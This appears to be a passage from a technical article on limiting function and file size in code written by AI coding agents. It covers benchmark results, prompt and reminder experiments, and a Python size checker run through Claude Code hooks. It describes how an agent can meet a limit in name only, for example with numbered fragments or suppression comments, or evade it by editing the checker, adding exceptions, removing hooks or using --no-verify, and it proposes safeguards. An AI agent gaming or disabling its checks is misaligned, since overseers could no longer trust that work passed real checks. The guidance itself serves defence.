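With the prompt, GPT 5.4 and GPT 5.5 scored below the human repositories' average of 0.34. This is good evidence that a general instruction about structure, even one that doesn't specify a number, can change how an agent divides its code.

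The result is weaker evidence about the part of the prompt about function size, because the developers tested the whole prompt at once. The ban on god functions may have caused most of the effect, or the agent may have written fewer branches because it left out unnecessary error checks. The prompt also fell well short of keeping every function small. Even for GPT 5.5, functions above the threshold held about a fifth of the complexity on average. The prompt included an instruction about grouping functions into files, but the scores don't measure file length.

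The developers also tried a "plan-first" prompt, which tells the agent to outline its approach before writing code. This lowered erosion too, but by less. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard, GPT 5.3 Codex and GPT 5.4 each have a third run that is most likely the plan-first one, with erosion of 0.55 and 0.39 respectively. For these two models, forbidding bad structure probably worked better than asking for a plan.

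### A lower start and a continued rise

The prompts made the first version of each program cleaner, but erosion generally kept rising as the agent added features. An average over all checkpoints can hide this rise.

If a prompt lowers initial erosion but doesn't slow its rise, the size of the initial reduction matters a lot. Suppose erosion starts at 0.45 with the basic prompt and rises by 0.04 at each later checkpoint, reaching 0.73 at the eighth. If a better prompt lowers the start to 0.25 and the rise stays the same, erosion returns to 0.45 at the sixth checkpoint and reaches 0.53 at the eighth. The program is cleaner at every checkpoint than it would have been with the basic prompt, but the better prompt has only delayed the problem by five checkpoints.

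The developers examined this most closely in the 20-problem version, where the anti-slop prompt lowered erosion in 18 problems for GPT 5.3 Codex and in all 20 for GPT 5.4. But for both models, erosion rose at a rate not significantly different from the rate with the basic prompt. The 36-problem version gave the same general result, except that GPT 5.4 didn't fit the pattern of a continued rise. It did fit that pattern in the earlier test, so the exception is weak evidence that a prompt can stop the growth.

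The agent's own earlier code is a more likely cause of the rise than a fading instruction. If `main()` already handles six commands in a chain of `if` statements, the smallest change that adds a seventh is one more branch. Following a rule against god functions would mean restructuring working code, which the new specification doesn't require. McMillan found that compliance with a marker rule declined within a session, but here each checkpoint began with a new session and a fresh copy of the prompt, so fading is an unlikely explanation.

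A size rule would apply to that extra branch only if it covered existing functions the agent changes, not just new ones. SlopCodeBench didn't test whether agents would obey such a rule.

### What the cleaner code cost

Better structure brought no clear gain in correctness. The leaderboard doesn't label the prompts, but the erosion scores show which prompt each run used. In the table below, a strict pass means the agent passed all the tests for a checkpoint and for all earlier checkpoints. A single pass counts only the checkpoint's own tests.

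| Model and prompt | Erosion | Strict passes | Single passes | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex, basic | 0.64 | 11.2% | 26.0% | $0.66 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex, anti-slop | 0.42 | 11.2% | 23.5% | $0.73 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex, plan-first (probable) | 0.55 | 8.2% | 21.4% | $0.68 |
| GPT 5.4, basic | 0.51 | 10.7% | 23.5% | $0.72 |
| GPT 5.4, anti-slop | 0.28 | 9.2% | 25.5% | $0.90 |
| GPT 5.4, plan-first (probable) | 0.39 | 9.7% | 25.0% | $0.83 |
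| MiniMax M2.7, basic | 0.73 | 2.0% | 4.1% | $0.34 |
| MiniMax M2.7, anti-slop | 0.51 | 2.6% | 4.1% | $0.33 |

The anti-slop prompt had small, mixed effects on correctness. GPT 5.4's strict pass rate fell by three checkpoints out of 196, while its single pass rate rose by four. In the 20-problem version, the developers found no significant difference in any type of pass rate for GPT 5.3 Codex or GPT 5.4, but with so few problems they could easily have missed a difference of a few points.

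Cost rose by 25% for GPT 5.4 and 11% for GPT 5.3 Codex, and hardly changed for MiniMax M2.7. The increase for GPT 5.4 was larger in the 20-problem version, at 48% with the anti-slop prompt and 29% with plan-first. Results were much worse on some problems. On one that involves generating code from input and output examples, the anti-slop prompt raised the cost from $35 to $99 while the pass rate fell from 37.2% to 27.1%.

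So far, the benchmark offers little evidence that cleaner code makes later features easier to add, a benefit that might lead a team to accept these costs. The developers checked whether a program's erosion predicted how the agent would do at the next checkpoint. Its correlation with the pass rate was practically zero (−0.018), and its correlation with cost was weak (0.167). Changing the complexity threshold to 8 or 12, or the weight given to length, made no real difference. The total number of lines predicted both better, with correlations of −0.212 and 0.502, so the amount of code seems to affect the agent more than how unevenly its complexity is spread.

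An experiment on existing projects points the same way. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) used six pairs of repositories. The two in each pair behaved identically, but one had cleaner code, with lower complexity and fewer violations of a code checker's rules. Claude Code worked on 33 tasks across the pairs, in 660 trials. Its pass rate was the same in clean and messy code, but in clean code it used 7 to 8% fewer tokens and returned to files it had already opened 34% less often.

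That saving is smaller than the extra cost of the anti-slop prompt for GPT 5.4, but the two aren't directly comparable. A team pays for the clean structure while writing the code and saves each time an agent works on it later, so a long-lived project could save more than it spent. Neither experiment measured how much extra work large functions create for the people who review and maintain the code.

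### Whether newer models still do it

Models have improved since the prompt experiment, but the newer ones haven't clearly stopped writing overgrown functions. In November 2026, the leaderboard had these results for three models at two levels of reasoning effort:

| Model | Erosion, medium effort | Erosion, extra-high effort | Cost per checkpoint, medium and extra-high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.70 | 0.50 | $0.99 and $4.17 |
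| GPT 6 Astra | 0.70 | 0.56 | $1.33 and $3.87 |
| GPT 6 Sol | 0.79 | 0.75 | $1.25 and $2.64 |

Claude Fable 5.1, at extra-high effort, scored 0.47. All of these scores are above the human average, and GPT 6 Sol's code eroded more than GPT 5.4's and GPT 5.5's had with the basic prompt. The newer models did solve slightly more, and GPT 6 Astra had the highest strict pass rate, at 16.3%.

All three models had lower erosion with more reasoning, but it was expensive. Claude Opus 5.5's erosion fell by about 0.2 at four times the price, assuming both of its runs used the basic prompt. The anti-slop prompt lowered GPT 5.4's erosion by about as much and cost 25% extra. This compares different models, and each score comes from one pass through the benchmark, but it suggests trying a written instruction before paying for more reasoning.

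### Repeating the instruction after every edit

The agent receives the anti-slop prompt once per checkpoint. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) tested more frequent prompting on 35 of the 36 problems. Their harness added a message to the prompt after every turn in which the agent changed code. They used four newer models and ran each problem twice per condition.

In one condition, the message was a reminder to review each function the agent had just changed, simplify nested logic and "extract coherent responsibilities into clearly named helper functions". It also warned against pointless one-line wrappers and put correctness first. Like the anti-slop prompt, it gave no numeric target. In another condition, the message first listed each changed function with a cyclomatic complexity above 6, along with its score, and set a target of 6 or lower for every function. The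 same reminder followed.

| Model | Change in erosion from the reminder | Erosion with the reminder | Further change from the measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −0.383 | 0.046 | −0.045 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −0.202 | 0.430 | −0.428 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | −0.180 | 0.530 | −0.529 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −0.133 | 0.696 | −0.692 |

The reminder helped every model, which supports the earlier result that general advice about structure has an effect, but the size of the improvement varied widely. The reminder removed nearly all the erosion for Claude Haiku 5.5, so a developer using that model might conclude that a written instruction is enough. With GPT-6 Luna, about 70% of the complexity remained in functions above the threshold.

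The reminder's effect also depended on the kind of work. Chapados and colleagues ran the same conditions on Commit0, in which an agent rebuilds a Python library from its specification in one long session. The reminder clearly lowered erosion there for only two of the four models, by 0.078 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.036 for GPT-6 Luna. On SWE-EVO, in which an agent updates an established project to its next release, it changed erosion by less than 0.001 for every model. Most of the code in those projects was there before the agent started, so even a large improvement in the agent's own functions would barely change the total. SWE-EVO is therefore weak evidence about how the agent wrote new functions, but it does show that a reminder won't clean up an old codebase during ordinary work.

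The measurements were far more consistent, with average erosion on SlopCodeBench staying at or below 0.022 at every checkpoint for every model. The rise that continued under the anti-slop prompt almost disappeared, so programs don't have to erode as they grow.

The agents' edits show why the totals differ so much. When the message named the functions that were over the limit, 94 to 97% of them were within it by the end of the run. With only the reminder, 4 to 18% of the over-limit functions that agents edited ended up within it. The comparison is slightly unfair, because agents with only the reminder didn't know that the limit was 6. Still, they often returned to these functions (38 to 60% of the time, depending on the model) without making them simple enough.

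A frequent, specific message evidently doesn't improve structure unless it is about structure. In another condition, the message listed changed lines that the agent's tests didn't run. For three of the four models, erosion was 0.056 to 0.108 higher in this condition than with the reminder alone.

Much of the reduction in erosion came from splitting functions, as in the importer example. Chapados and colleagues recalculated the scores as if every function called from only one place were still part of the function that called it. For the three models other than Claude Haiku 5.5, only 8 to 18% of the reduction remained in runs with the complexity measurements, either alone or with the test measurements added. Splitting is still much of what a developer who wants small functions is looking for. The agents also simplified some of the logic, since the total number of branches fell by 14 to 21%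 for the same three models.

The complexity measurements caused no detectable loss of correctness. Averaged over the models, the share of hidden tests that passed was 0.3 percentage points higher with the measurements than with the reminder (95% interval −1.2 to +1.8). The share was 1.4 points lower with the reminder than with no message (interval −3.3 to +0.5), so the reminder may have slightly reduced correctness.

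No condition stated the limit of 6 without also measuring the code, although that case matters most for a context file. The message with measurements introduced the limit together with the names of the functions that broke it and a prompt to fix them straight away. Stating the limit alone might work nearly as well as the measurements or hardly better than the reminder, and Chapados and colleagues suggest testing this.

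### Asking for a cleanup afterward

A developer can also let the program grow and then ask the agent to refactor it. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) tested how many times that request is worth making. It repeatedly asked Codex and Claude Code, running five models between them, to refactor the same code, and used two analysis tools to measure the result after each request.

The first request sharply reduced cognitive complexity, a measure of how hard code is to follow, and the number of patterns that usually indicate poor design. Later requests brought only marginal gains on these measures, but the agents kept editing, which added code and increased coupling, the degree to which parts of a program depend on one another.

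The tools didn't report function length separately, and the experiment, unlike SlopCodeBench, didn't add features between requests. For a program that already has a 240-line `main()`, the results support asking for one cleanup, then checking the function's length before asking for another.

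## What a size limit costs and how it can be met in name only

A size limit gives an agent one more requirement to meet while it tries to make the program work. The quality prompts in *SlopCodeBench* (2026) barely changed how many checkpoints agents passed, but broader rules about structure have hurt agents' performance much more. An agent can also meet a line limit without making the code any easier to read or change.

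### What structural rules cost

In *Constraint decay*, Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026) had agents build the same web service under different sets of structural rules. The service was the back end of a blogging site, with 19 operations such as posting an article or following another user. The specification and the tests stayed the same throughout. The tests sent 32 requests to the finished service and made 291 checks on its responses.

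One kind of rule required four layers of code, each in its own directory, and let a layer import only from those below it. Another required a particular database, PostgreSQL or SQLite. The last required an object-relational mapper (ORM), a library that lets a program handle database records as objects without writing its own queries. Combining these rules across eight web frameworks gave 80 tasks, which most models attempted three times each. Three of the costlier setups ran on only 16 of the tasks, and they fill the last three rows of this table:

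| Harness and model | Checks passed, no structural rules | One rule | Two rules | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-SWE-Agent, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 86.4% | 66.4% | 52.6% | 46.1% |
| OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 73.0% | 51.7% | 42.7% | 27.6% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5-mini | 65.8% | 63.2% | 56.7% | 52.2% |
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 95.6% | 97.0% | 87.3% | 78.6% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, Kimi-K2.5 | 85.4% | 70.9% | 62.9% | 53.7% |
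| Mini-SWE-Agent, GPT-5.2 | 78.2% | 49.3% | 27.1% | 48.0% |

Eight combinations of harness and model passed more than half of the checks without structural rules. With all three rules, the share they passed fell by an average of 30 percentage points. The decline wasn't always steady. GPT-5.2 recovered in the last column, but each figure in the bottom three rows comes from only 12 runs. Passing most checks also didn't mean the service was finished. With all three rules, MiniMax-M2.5 in OpenHands met every requirement in only 8.3% of runs.

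The agents mostly obeyed the structural rules but wrote services that didn't work. Programs checked whether each run followed the rules for layers, the database and the ORM, and a run that broke any of them scored zero. Without that penalty, the average loss would still have been 28 points.

Dente and colleagues used a language model to classify the failed runs of two models. About 71% were logic errors, in which the service started but behaved incorrectly. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, nearly half of those errors were in the database code, where queries returned the wrong records or calls to the database library crashed. For MiniMax-M2.5, half came from the Fastify framework rejecting certain requests with an empty body. Results also varied widely by framework, with three models passing an average of about 50% of checks in Express, Koa and Flask, but only about 25% in Django and FastAPI, which rely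 more on built-in conventions.

None of these rules limited the length of functions or files, so the 30-point loss isn't an estimate of the loss a size limit would cause. Much of it came from requiring a database. In pairs of tasks that differed by one rule, the loss was 19.3 points when that rule required PostgreSQL and 14.3 when it required SQLite. Requiring a database also does more than constrain the code's structure, because an agent without that rule could keep its records in memory.

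The architecture rule is the closest to a size limit, since it also tells the agent to divide its code. It lowered scores by 9.1 points on average. A size limit probably reduces them less, because the agent can choose where to divide the code and can wait until the program works. Consistent with this, Chapados and colleagues found that complexity measurements alone caused no detectable loss of correctness. When their messages also listed untested lines, agents' hidden-test pass rate on SlopCodeBench was 1.7 points lower than with the reminder alone (95% interval −3.6 to +0.1). A second analysis of the same comparison did show a significant drop, so a small loss is possible.

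Structural rules can also make an agent more expensive to run. In the experiment by Dente and colleagues, every combination of harness and model used about two to seven times as many input tokens with all three rules as with none.

### Complying without improving the code

Suppose an agent has written the spreadsheet importer as one 100-line function, and the limits are 40 source lines per function and 400 per file. The file is nearly full. The agent could comply like this (shortened, with `import_part_1` left out):

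```python
from misc import import_part_3

def import_customers(path):
    s = {"path": path, "seen": set(), "kept": []}
    import_part_1(s)
    import_part_2(s)
    import_part_3(s)
    return s["customers"]

def import_part_2(s):
    for row in get_rows(s):
        email = row["email"].strip().lower(); new = email not in s["seen"]; s["seen"].add(email)
        if new: s["kept"].append(row)

def get_rows(s):
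    return s["rows"]
```

Every function is now short, but the importer is harder to follow than it was. `import_part_2` works only after `import_part_1` has put the rows into the dictionary `s`, and a reader can't tell this from its name or parameter. To test `import_part_2` alone, a developer would first have to work out what `s` should contain. The reader also has to open `misc.py` to find the last third of the process, and look up `get_rows` to learn that it does almost nothing.

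A line count misses all of this, but other measurements can reveal it:

| What the agent did | Measurement that reveals it |
|---|---|
| Cut one function into numbered parts that share state | Function length after putting each function with only one caller back into that caller, and the number of values the parts share |
| Put several statements on one line | Statements per function (`import_part_2` has 4 source lines but 6 statements inside it) |
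| Added a one-line wrapper | Number of single-statement functions with only one caller |
| Moved code to a miscellaneous file | Coupling between files, such as how many functions in `misc.py` serve only one other file |

The first measurement also flags good code. A version of `import_customers` that calls `read_rows`, `build_customers` and `save_customers` would grow just as long if someone inlined those helpers. The number of shared values separates the two versions better. The good version passes the rows from the first step to the second and the customers from the second to the third, while any part of the bad version can read or change five values in `s`.

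### How often agents do this

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Systems via Pressure Fields and Temporal Decay*, a 2026 paper on coordinating agents, gives excessive splitting as an example of Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The paper recommends combining several independent measures and checking them against human judgment. It presents the splitting as a risk but doesn't count how often agents do it, and no study seems to have done so for a size limit.

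The work by Chapados and colleagues is the closest evidence, because their agents mostly met a complexity limit by splitting functions. This was clearest on Commit0, where the total number of branches changed by 4% or less for two of the four models while erosion fell.

The researchers reviewed the 20 largest reductions in erosion from two models and found that 17 split the code sensibly, into named concepts that a developer could test. On SlopCodeBench, three models' programs were also 3 to 10% shorter overall with the complexity measurements, which would be surprising if the agents had added many empty wrappers. But 20 selected cases can't establish how often the splits are sensible, and the messages in this experiment forbade arbitrary one-line wrappers, so a bare limit might produce worse splits.

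Developers remove few of the functions that agents write. In *What to Cut?*, Watanabe, Shirai and colleagues (2026) followed 12,343 functions that agents added in 1,664 merged Python pull requests. Only 2.6% of the functions were removed before the merge, though the share was 9.9% in pull requests that changed after opening.

The deleted functions tended to be longer than the ones that stayed, so reviewers weren't mainly deleting tiny wrappers. Pointless wrappers could still be common, because any that reviewers let through count among the functions that stayed. Watanabe and colleagues also didn't look at whether any of the projects had a size rule.

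An experiment with Java programs shows a less obvious way that small code can be poorly structured. In *Can LLMs Produce Better Object-Oriented Designs than Human-Involved Development?* (Zhang, Wen and Tempero, 2026), three models wrote the board game Kalah 90 times each under three prompts. The most detailed prompt asked for classes based on the game's concepts, one responsibility per class, and "short methods and small classes". The researchers kept the programs that passed all the tests and compared them with 93 student projects from 2021, before AI coding tools were common.

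With the detailed prompt, the largest class typically held 41 to 52% of a program's code, depending on the model, compared with 31% in the students' projects. The models' programs had classes for only two or three of the game's six main concepts, while the students' typically had five. The detailed prompt did help, since the largest class held 50 to 100% of the code when the prompt gave no design advice.

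Yet these classes weren't long. The median program was about 160 to 300 lines long, so the largest class would be roughly 80 to 130 lines. A class that size would meet almost any limit on file length, even though it did work that belonged in several classes.

*Complexity concentration as a god-class and god-method detector* (Sagenschneider, 2026) cites this experiment as evidence that detectors with fixed thresholds miss concentrated complexity in model-written projects. The evidence that detectors miss more in model-written code is thin. The tools that Zhang and colleagues used generally reported fewer design problems in the models' code, despite the larger share in one class, but the researchers didn't test whether a detector should have flagged those classes, and a 100-line class is hardly oversized. Sagenschneider also cites a study of real repositories in which files credited to AI had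 class measurements close to those of human code.

A detector could instead compare each file with the rest of its own project. Sagenschneider tested such a rule on 171 Java repositories, checking whether it found the same god classes (classes that do too much) as PMD, a code checker. The result was inconclusive. The rule found these classes about as well as a fixed cutoff but flagged about twice as many other classes.

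The god classes it missed typically had 32 methods, and about three quarters of them had no method complex enough to exceed PMD's threshold. A class like that can satisfy a limit on every function and still do too much. A file limit might catch such classes, but their median length was only 272 lines, so a 400-line limit would miss many of them.

### Small files when agents do the reading

Programmers keep files short partly because people can hold only so much in mind. Ustynov (2026), in *Beyond Human-Readable*, argues that this reason weakens when agents do most of the reading, and that splitting code then adds more overhead because an agent needs a tool call to open each file. Ustynov estimates that reading an 800-line file takes one tool call and 5,000 to 10,000 tokens. Reading the same logic in 15 files would take 15 calls and over 20,000 tokens, because each file adds imports and other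 boilerplate.

These are estimates, and Ustynov's only experiment compared log formats. The example is also extreme, because splitting 800 lines into 15 files puts about 53 lines of the original code in each, whereas a 400-line limit would require only two or three files. The comparison also depends on the agent having to read every file. If a task involved two of the 15 files, the agent would read about 2,700 tokens, fewer than if it read the single large file.

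Ustynov acknowledges an argument for small files, which is that language models make weaker use of information in the middle of a long prompt. This counts against large files only when an agent reads them whole. An agent that opens all 15 small files in one session also ends up with a long prompt. Short files help when the agent can tell from their names that it doesn't need to open most of them.

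Agents can also search a large file and read only the relevant parts. In *Why the push for Agentic*, a thread on the Cursor code editor's forum, a developer who had been strict about keeping modules under 800 lines reports that they noticed one had grown past 3,000 without causing problems. The developer credits GPT-5 models, which searched for the blocks they needed. This is one account of one module, so it shows only that a large file doesn't always cause trouble.

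Measurements suggest that very large files hurt a model's performance. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) tested models on commits from open-source projects and found that their success first rose with the size of the file or function, then fell. The researchers suggest that very small files and functions give a model too little information about the task. Harder tasks may also be more common in large files, so size may not explain the whole decline.

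In *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026) ran three models on 465 pull requests from 246 repositories. Four agents reviewed each pull request and a fifth fixed the problems they found. CodeHealth scores how easy a file is to maintain, from 1 to 10, and is sold by CodeScene, which employs one of the researchers. Each extra point was associated with 3.5 to 6.1% fewer tokens. At that rate, a typical healthy pull request (9.7) would use about 22 to 35% fewer tokens than a typical unhealthy one (2.8).

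When Gullstrand Heander and colleagues adjusted for file size, the association between unhealthy code and higher cost disappeared. They interpret this as a sign that unhealthy code costs more because its files are larger. Agents took more turns to review unhealthy code but didn't write more comments. Their study is better evidence than Ustynov's estimate because it uses real reviews. However, they didn't change any file's length, and they don't identify a length at which costs begin to rise.

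People still review much of what agents write, but they usually read the changes rather than whole files, so the size of a pull request may matter more to them than the length of a file. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that "too large" was one of the top three reasons for rejecting agents' pull requests. A file limit can make this worse, because splitting a file moves hundreds of lines and can hide a small change in behavior. *Agentic Refactoring* (2025) recommends that developers keep agents from mixing refactoring with changes in behavior. Mixing them makes it harder to verify that the program still works as before. A team can ask the agent to put the split in a separate pull request.

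The two sides disagree more about extreme limits than ordinary ones. The measurements support avoiding files of thousands of lines, and Ustynov's argument is strongest against 50-line files. A limit of around 400 lines avoids both extremes.

### When long code is the better choice

Some functions are long because their problem is complicated. Sagenschneider gives parsers, solvers and state machines as examples of code whose complexity may belong where it is. A parser might read a formula one character at a time, keeping track of its position, what it has read and what can come next. If an agent cuts a 120-line parser into eight functions, most of them will need all three values and change at least one, so they will share state just as the numbered importer's parts did. The original parser keeps the whole process in one place, though a reviewer may well call it too long, as most do once a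 function reaches about 26 lines.

Length is also fairly harmless in code that has no branches, such as a function that returns a table of country codes. Splitting 250 country codes among seven functions would only make a country's code harder to find. A long list of simple cases, each with one line of code, is also fairly harmless. Such a function has high cyclomatic complexity, but a reader can go straight to the relevant case.

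A script that upgrades a database may have 20 steps that must run once, in order. Keeping them in one function lets a reviewer check the order without jumping between functions. It also makes sense to delay splitting an old function that has no tests, since nobody could tell whether the agent had changed its behavior. The team can write the tests first and then ask for the split.

Ustynov suggests dividing code into files according to what a team deploys, tests or develops separately. By that standard, a 600-line file whose functions always change together can stay whole. So can an installation script that people download as a single file, because splitting it would make it harder to use.

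As with generated code, the rule should name each exception:

> The only other exceptions to the size limits are `parse_formula` in `src/formula.py`, `country_codes` in `src/countries.py` and the file `scripts/install.py`. Ask before adding another.

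## Enforcing the limit with automatic checks

A written size limit makes short functions more likely, while an automatic check counts the lines and gives the same result however long the session has run. Some checks only add a message to the prompt, and the model still has to act on it, as with any other instruction. Others stop the agent from finishing its turn, committing its work or merging it while a function is over the limit.

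Even a report is a better instruction than the original rule, because it names the function when the agent can fix it. In the experiment by Chapados and colleagues, agents fixed nearly all the functions named in messages, but few when given only a general reminder.

A short written statement of the limit is probably worth keeping even when an automatic check enforces it. In *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*, dos Santos, Costa and colleagues (2026) treat instructions that repeat a linter's rules as a fault, which they call Lint Leakage. They found it in 62 of 100 context files from popular open-source projects. They argue that the repetition takes up space in the prompt for a rule that a tool already enforces, but they took their list of faults from 14 web articles, not from experiments. The argument is convincing for indentation, which a formatter corrects automatically. Formatters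 don't split functions, though, so an agent that learns of the limit only after writing 200 lines has to do much of the work twice.

### Where a check can run

| Check | What starts it | What it can block | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command named in the context file | The agent, if it runs the command | Nothing | Sessions where the agent doesn't run it |
| Hook after each edit | The harness's edit and write tools | Nothing, because the edit has already happened | Files changed by shell commands |
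| Hook at the end of a turn | The agent finishing its response | The end of the turn | Turns that the user interrupts |
| Check before a commit | `git commit` | The commit | Commits that skip the check |
| Check on the shared server | A pull request | The merge | Direct pushes, if the server allows them |

The simplest approach is to add a line to the context file telling the agent to run a linter before it finishes and fix whatever the linter reports. This works in Codex CLI, Claude Code or any other agent that can run commands. The agent receives the linter's full output and can rerun the linter after each fix. But the line is only an instruction, and an agent can fail to run the linter just as it can fail to follow the limit.

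A hook removes that choice, because the harness runs the command itself. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* lists the points at which Claude Code can do this, including `PostToolUse`, after a successful tool call, and `Stop`, when the agent finishes responding. What Claude Code does next depends on the command's exit code, a number a program returns when it ends. Code 0 means success. With code 2, Claude Code passes the command's error output to the model, and at `Stop` it also makes the agent continue.

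Exit codes other than 2 usually have no effect on the agent. ESLint and Ruff both return 1 when they find violations, so Claude Code would show the user an error notice and carry on. ESLint also writes its report to standard output, while Claude Code reads the message for the model from standard error. A hook for ESLint therefore needs to redirect the report and change the exit code, as in `npx eslint src >&2 || exit 2`.

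A hook on the edit and write tools doesn't run when the agent changes a file with a shell command. When every change matters, Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* recommends a `Stop` hook that scans the whole working tree. Claude Code overrides such a hook after it blocks eight times in a row with no tool call in between, so the agent can still finish with a violation. An agent that keeps calling tools can continue for much longer, so a team that leaves agents unattended should cap the cost of a session.

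Git can run a check before each commit, whichever agent made the changes. If the check fails, git blocks the commit, and the agent sees the error in its command's output. However, git doesn't install these checks when someone clones a repository, and `git commit --no-verify` skips them.

A team could use another hook to block that option, but matching the text of commands is unreliable. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026), a case study of a personal repository that several agents edited daily, describes a hook meant to block `git reset --hard`. The hook missed the command when another option came directly after `git`, and it blocked a harmless edit that only quoted a forbidden command.

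The server check is the hardest for an agent to avoid because it runs on a machine the agent doesn't control. On GitHub, a team can run it on every pull request and require it to pass before merging. But the result is delayed, so the session may be over by the time the check fails. The agent learns of the failure only if it looks up the result or someone starts a new session to fix it. The earlier checks avoid this delay, and the server check catches what they miss.

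### A working check for Python

The following script applies the earlier sample rule and its exceptions. It assumes that the shared main branch is called `origin/main`. The project would save it as `tools/check_size.py`:

```python
"""Report changed Python code that breaks the size limits."""
import ast, io, os, subprocess, sys, tokenize
from pathlib import Path

FUNCTION_LIMIT, FILE_LIMIT = 40, 400
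SKIP = ("tests/", "src/generated/", "scripts/install.py")
ALLOWED = {"src/formula.py: parse_formula",
           "src/countries.py: country_codes"}
FUNCTIONS = (ast.FunctionDef, ast.AsyncFunctionDef)
DOCUMENTED = (ast.Module, ast.ClassDef, *FUNCTIONS)
NOT_CODE = {tokenize.COMMENT, tokenize.NL, tokenize.NEWLINE,
            tokenize.INDENT, tokenize.DEDENT, tokenize.ENDMARKER}

def git(*args, check=True):
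    return subprocess.run(["git", *args], capture_output=True,
                          text=True, check=check).stdout

def code_lines(source, tree):
    lines = set()
    for token in tokenize.generate_tokens(io.StringIO(source).readline):
        if token.type not in NOT_CODE:
            lines.update(range(token.start[0], token.end[0] + 1))
    for node in ast.walk(tree):
        if isinstance(node, DOCUMENTED) and ast.get_docstring(node):
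            doc = node.body[0]
            lines -= set(range(doc.lineno, doc.end_lineno + 1))
    return lines

def functions(node, prefix=""):
    for child in ast.iter_child_nodes(node):
        if isinstance(child, FUNCTIONS):
            yield prefix + child.name, child
        elif isinstance(child, ast.ClassDef):
            yield from functions(child, f"{prefix}{child.name}.")
        else:
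            yield from functions(child, prefix)

def sizes(source):
    tree = ast.parse(source)
    lines = code_lines(source, tree)
    result = {"whole file": len(lines)}
    for name, node in functions(tree):
        size = len(lines & set(range(node.lineno, node.end_lineno + 1)))
        result[name] = max(size, result.get(name, 0))
    return result

def problems(base, path):
    before = sizes(git("show", f"{base}:{path}", check=False))
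    for name, size in sizes(Path(path).read_text()).items():
        limit = FILE_LIMIT if name == "whole file" else FUNCTION_LIMIT
        limit = max(limit, before.get(name, 0))
        if size > limit and f"{path}: {name}" not in ALLOWED:
            yield f"{path}: {name} has {size} source lines (maximum {limit})"

os.chdir(git("rev-parse", "--show-toplevel").strip())
base = git("merge-base", "HEAD", "origin/main").strip()
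changed = git("diff", "--name-only", "--diff-filter=d", base)
changed += git("ls-files", "--others", "--exclude-standard")
found = [problem for path in changed.splitlines()
         if path.endswith(".py") and not path.startswith(SKIP)
         for problem in problems(base, path)]
if found:
    print("\n".join(found), file=sys.stderr)
    sys.exit(2)
```

In Claude Code, this addition to `.claude/settings.json` runs the script after each edit and at the end of each turn:

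```json
{
  "hooks": {
    "PostToolUse": [{
      "matcher": "Edit|Write",
      "hooks": [{
        "type": "command",
        "command": "python3 \"$CLAUDE_PROJECT_DIR\"/tools/check_size.py"
      }]
    }],
    "Stop": [{
      "hooks": [{
        "type": "command",
        "command": "python3 \"$CLAUDE_PROJECT_DIR\"/tools/check_size.py"
      }]
    }]
  }
}
```

The commit check and the server can run the same script, since both treat any exit code other than 0 as a failure. The server has to fetch the project's history first, because the script compares the new code with the main branch. A JavaScript project could use ESLint's built-in rules for function and file length instead.

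Suppose the agent writes the spreadsheet importer as one function with 63 source lines. Claude Code runs the script as soon as the write succeeds, and the script returns code 2 with this message:

> src/importer.py: import_customers has 63 source lines (maximum 40)

The message enters the prompt before the next model call. The model moves the reading, building and saving steps into three helpers. This edit triggers the script again, which prints nothing because every function is now within the limit. The agent reruns the tests, since splitting a function can break it, and ends its turn. If the agent had ignored the message, the `Stop` hook would have kept it from ending its turn and repeated the message.

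The edit hook will sometimes flag a problem too early. For example, an agent may briefly push the file over 400 lines by copying code into helpers before deleting the original. If these warnings lead to pointless edits, the team can keep only the `Stop` hook. If an edit leaves a syntax error in the file, the script crashes with code 1, which doesn't block anything in Claude Code but would still fail the commit and server checks.

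Testing the setup with a function that is deliberately too long is worthwhile because a mistyped script path would let every turn end without a check. Python returns code 2 if it can't find the script, but at `Stop`, Claude Code treats code 2 with a "No such file or directory" message as a harmless error, according to Anthropic. The `onFailure` setting, which makes other failed hooks block, has no effect on `Stop` hooks.

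### Old code and ways around the check

The script checks only changed files and compares each function with its version on the main branch. The maximum is 40 lines or the function's previous length, whichever is greater. This keeps the check useful in a project with hundreds of old violations, because functions that were already too long fail only if they grow. If the agent shortens a long function, the shorter length becomes the new maximum after the merge.

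Other tools record existing violations in a file, as complexipy does for complexity. ESLint can also do this, but it records only how many times each file breaks each rule, so a 200-line function it has already counted could grow to 300 lines without causing a failure. Comparing versions in git catches that growth and leaves no list to maintain. However, the script treats a function as new if the agent renames it or moves it to another file, so moving a long function unchanged causes a failure. A person can review such moves in a separate pull request and approve an exception.

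Two pull requests can also break the limit together when neither does alone. If a file has 380 lines and each pull request adds 15, both pass at 395, but the merged file has 410. The next comparison would accept 410 as the file's previous length. Requiring each pull request to be up to date with the main branch before merging prevents this.

An agent can also make a linter pass by adding a comment that suppresses the rule instead of shortening the code. For example, `// eslint-disable-next-line max-lines-per-function` suppresses ESLint's function-length rule on the next line, and `# noqa: PLR0915` suppresses Ruff's statement limit on the line where it appears. A team should count each new comment like this as a violation. Running ESLint with `--no-inline-config` or Ruff with `--ignore-noqa` makes the linter ignore these comments.

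The Python script has no such comments, but the agent could raise `FUNCTION_LIMIT`, add a function to `ALLOWED` or remove the hook. The server should therefore run the main branch's copy of the script, and a person should have to approve any change to the script, its exceptions or the server's settings. For Claude Code, an organization can put the hooks in settings that only its administrators control. Setting `disableAllHooks` in project or personal settings doesn't turn those hooks off.

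### What feedback from checks achieved in experiments

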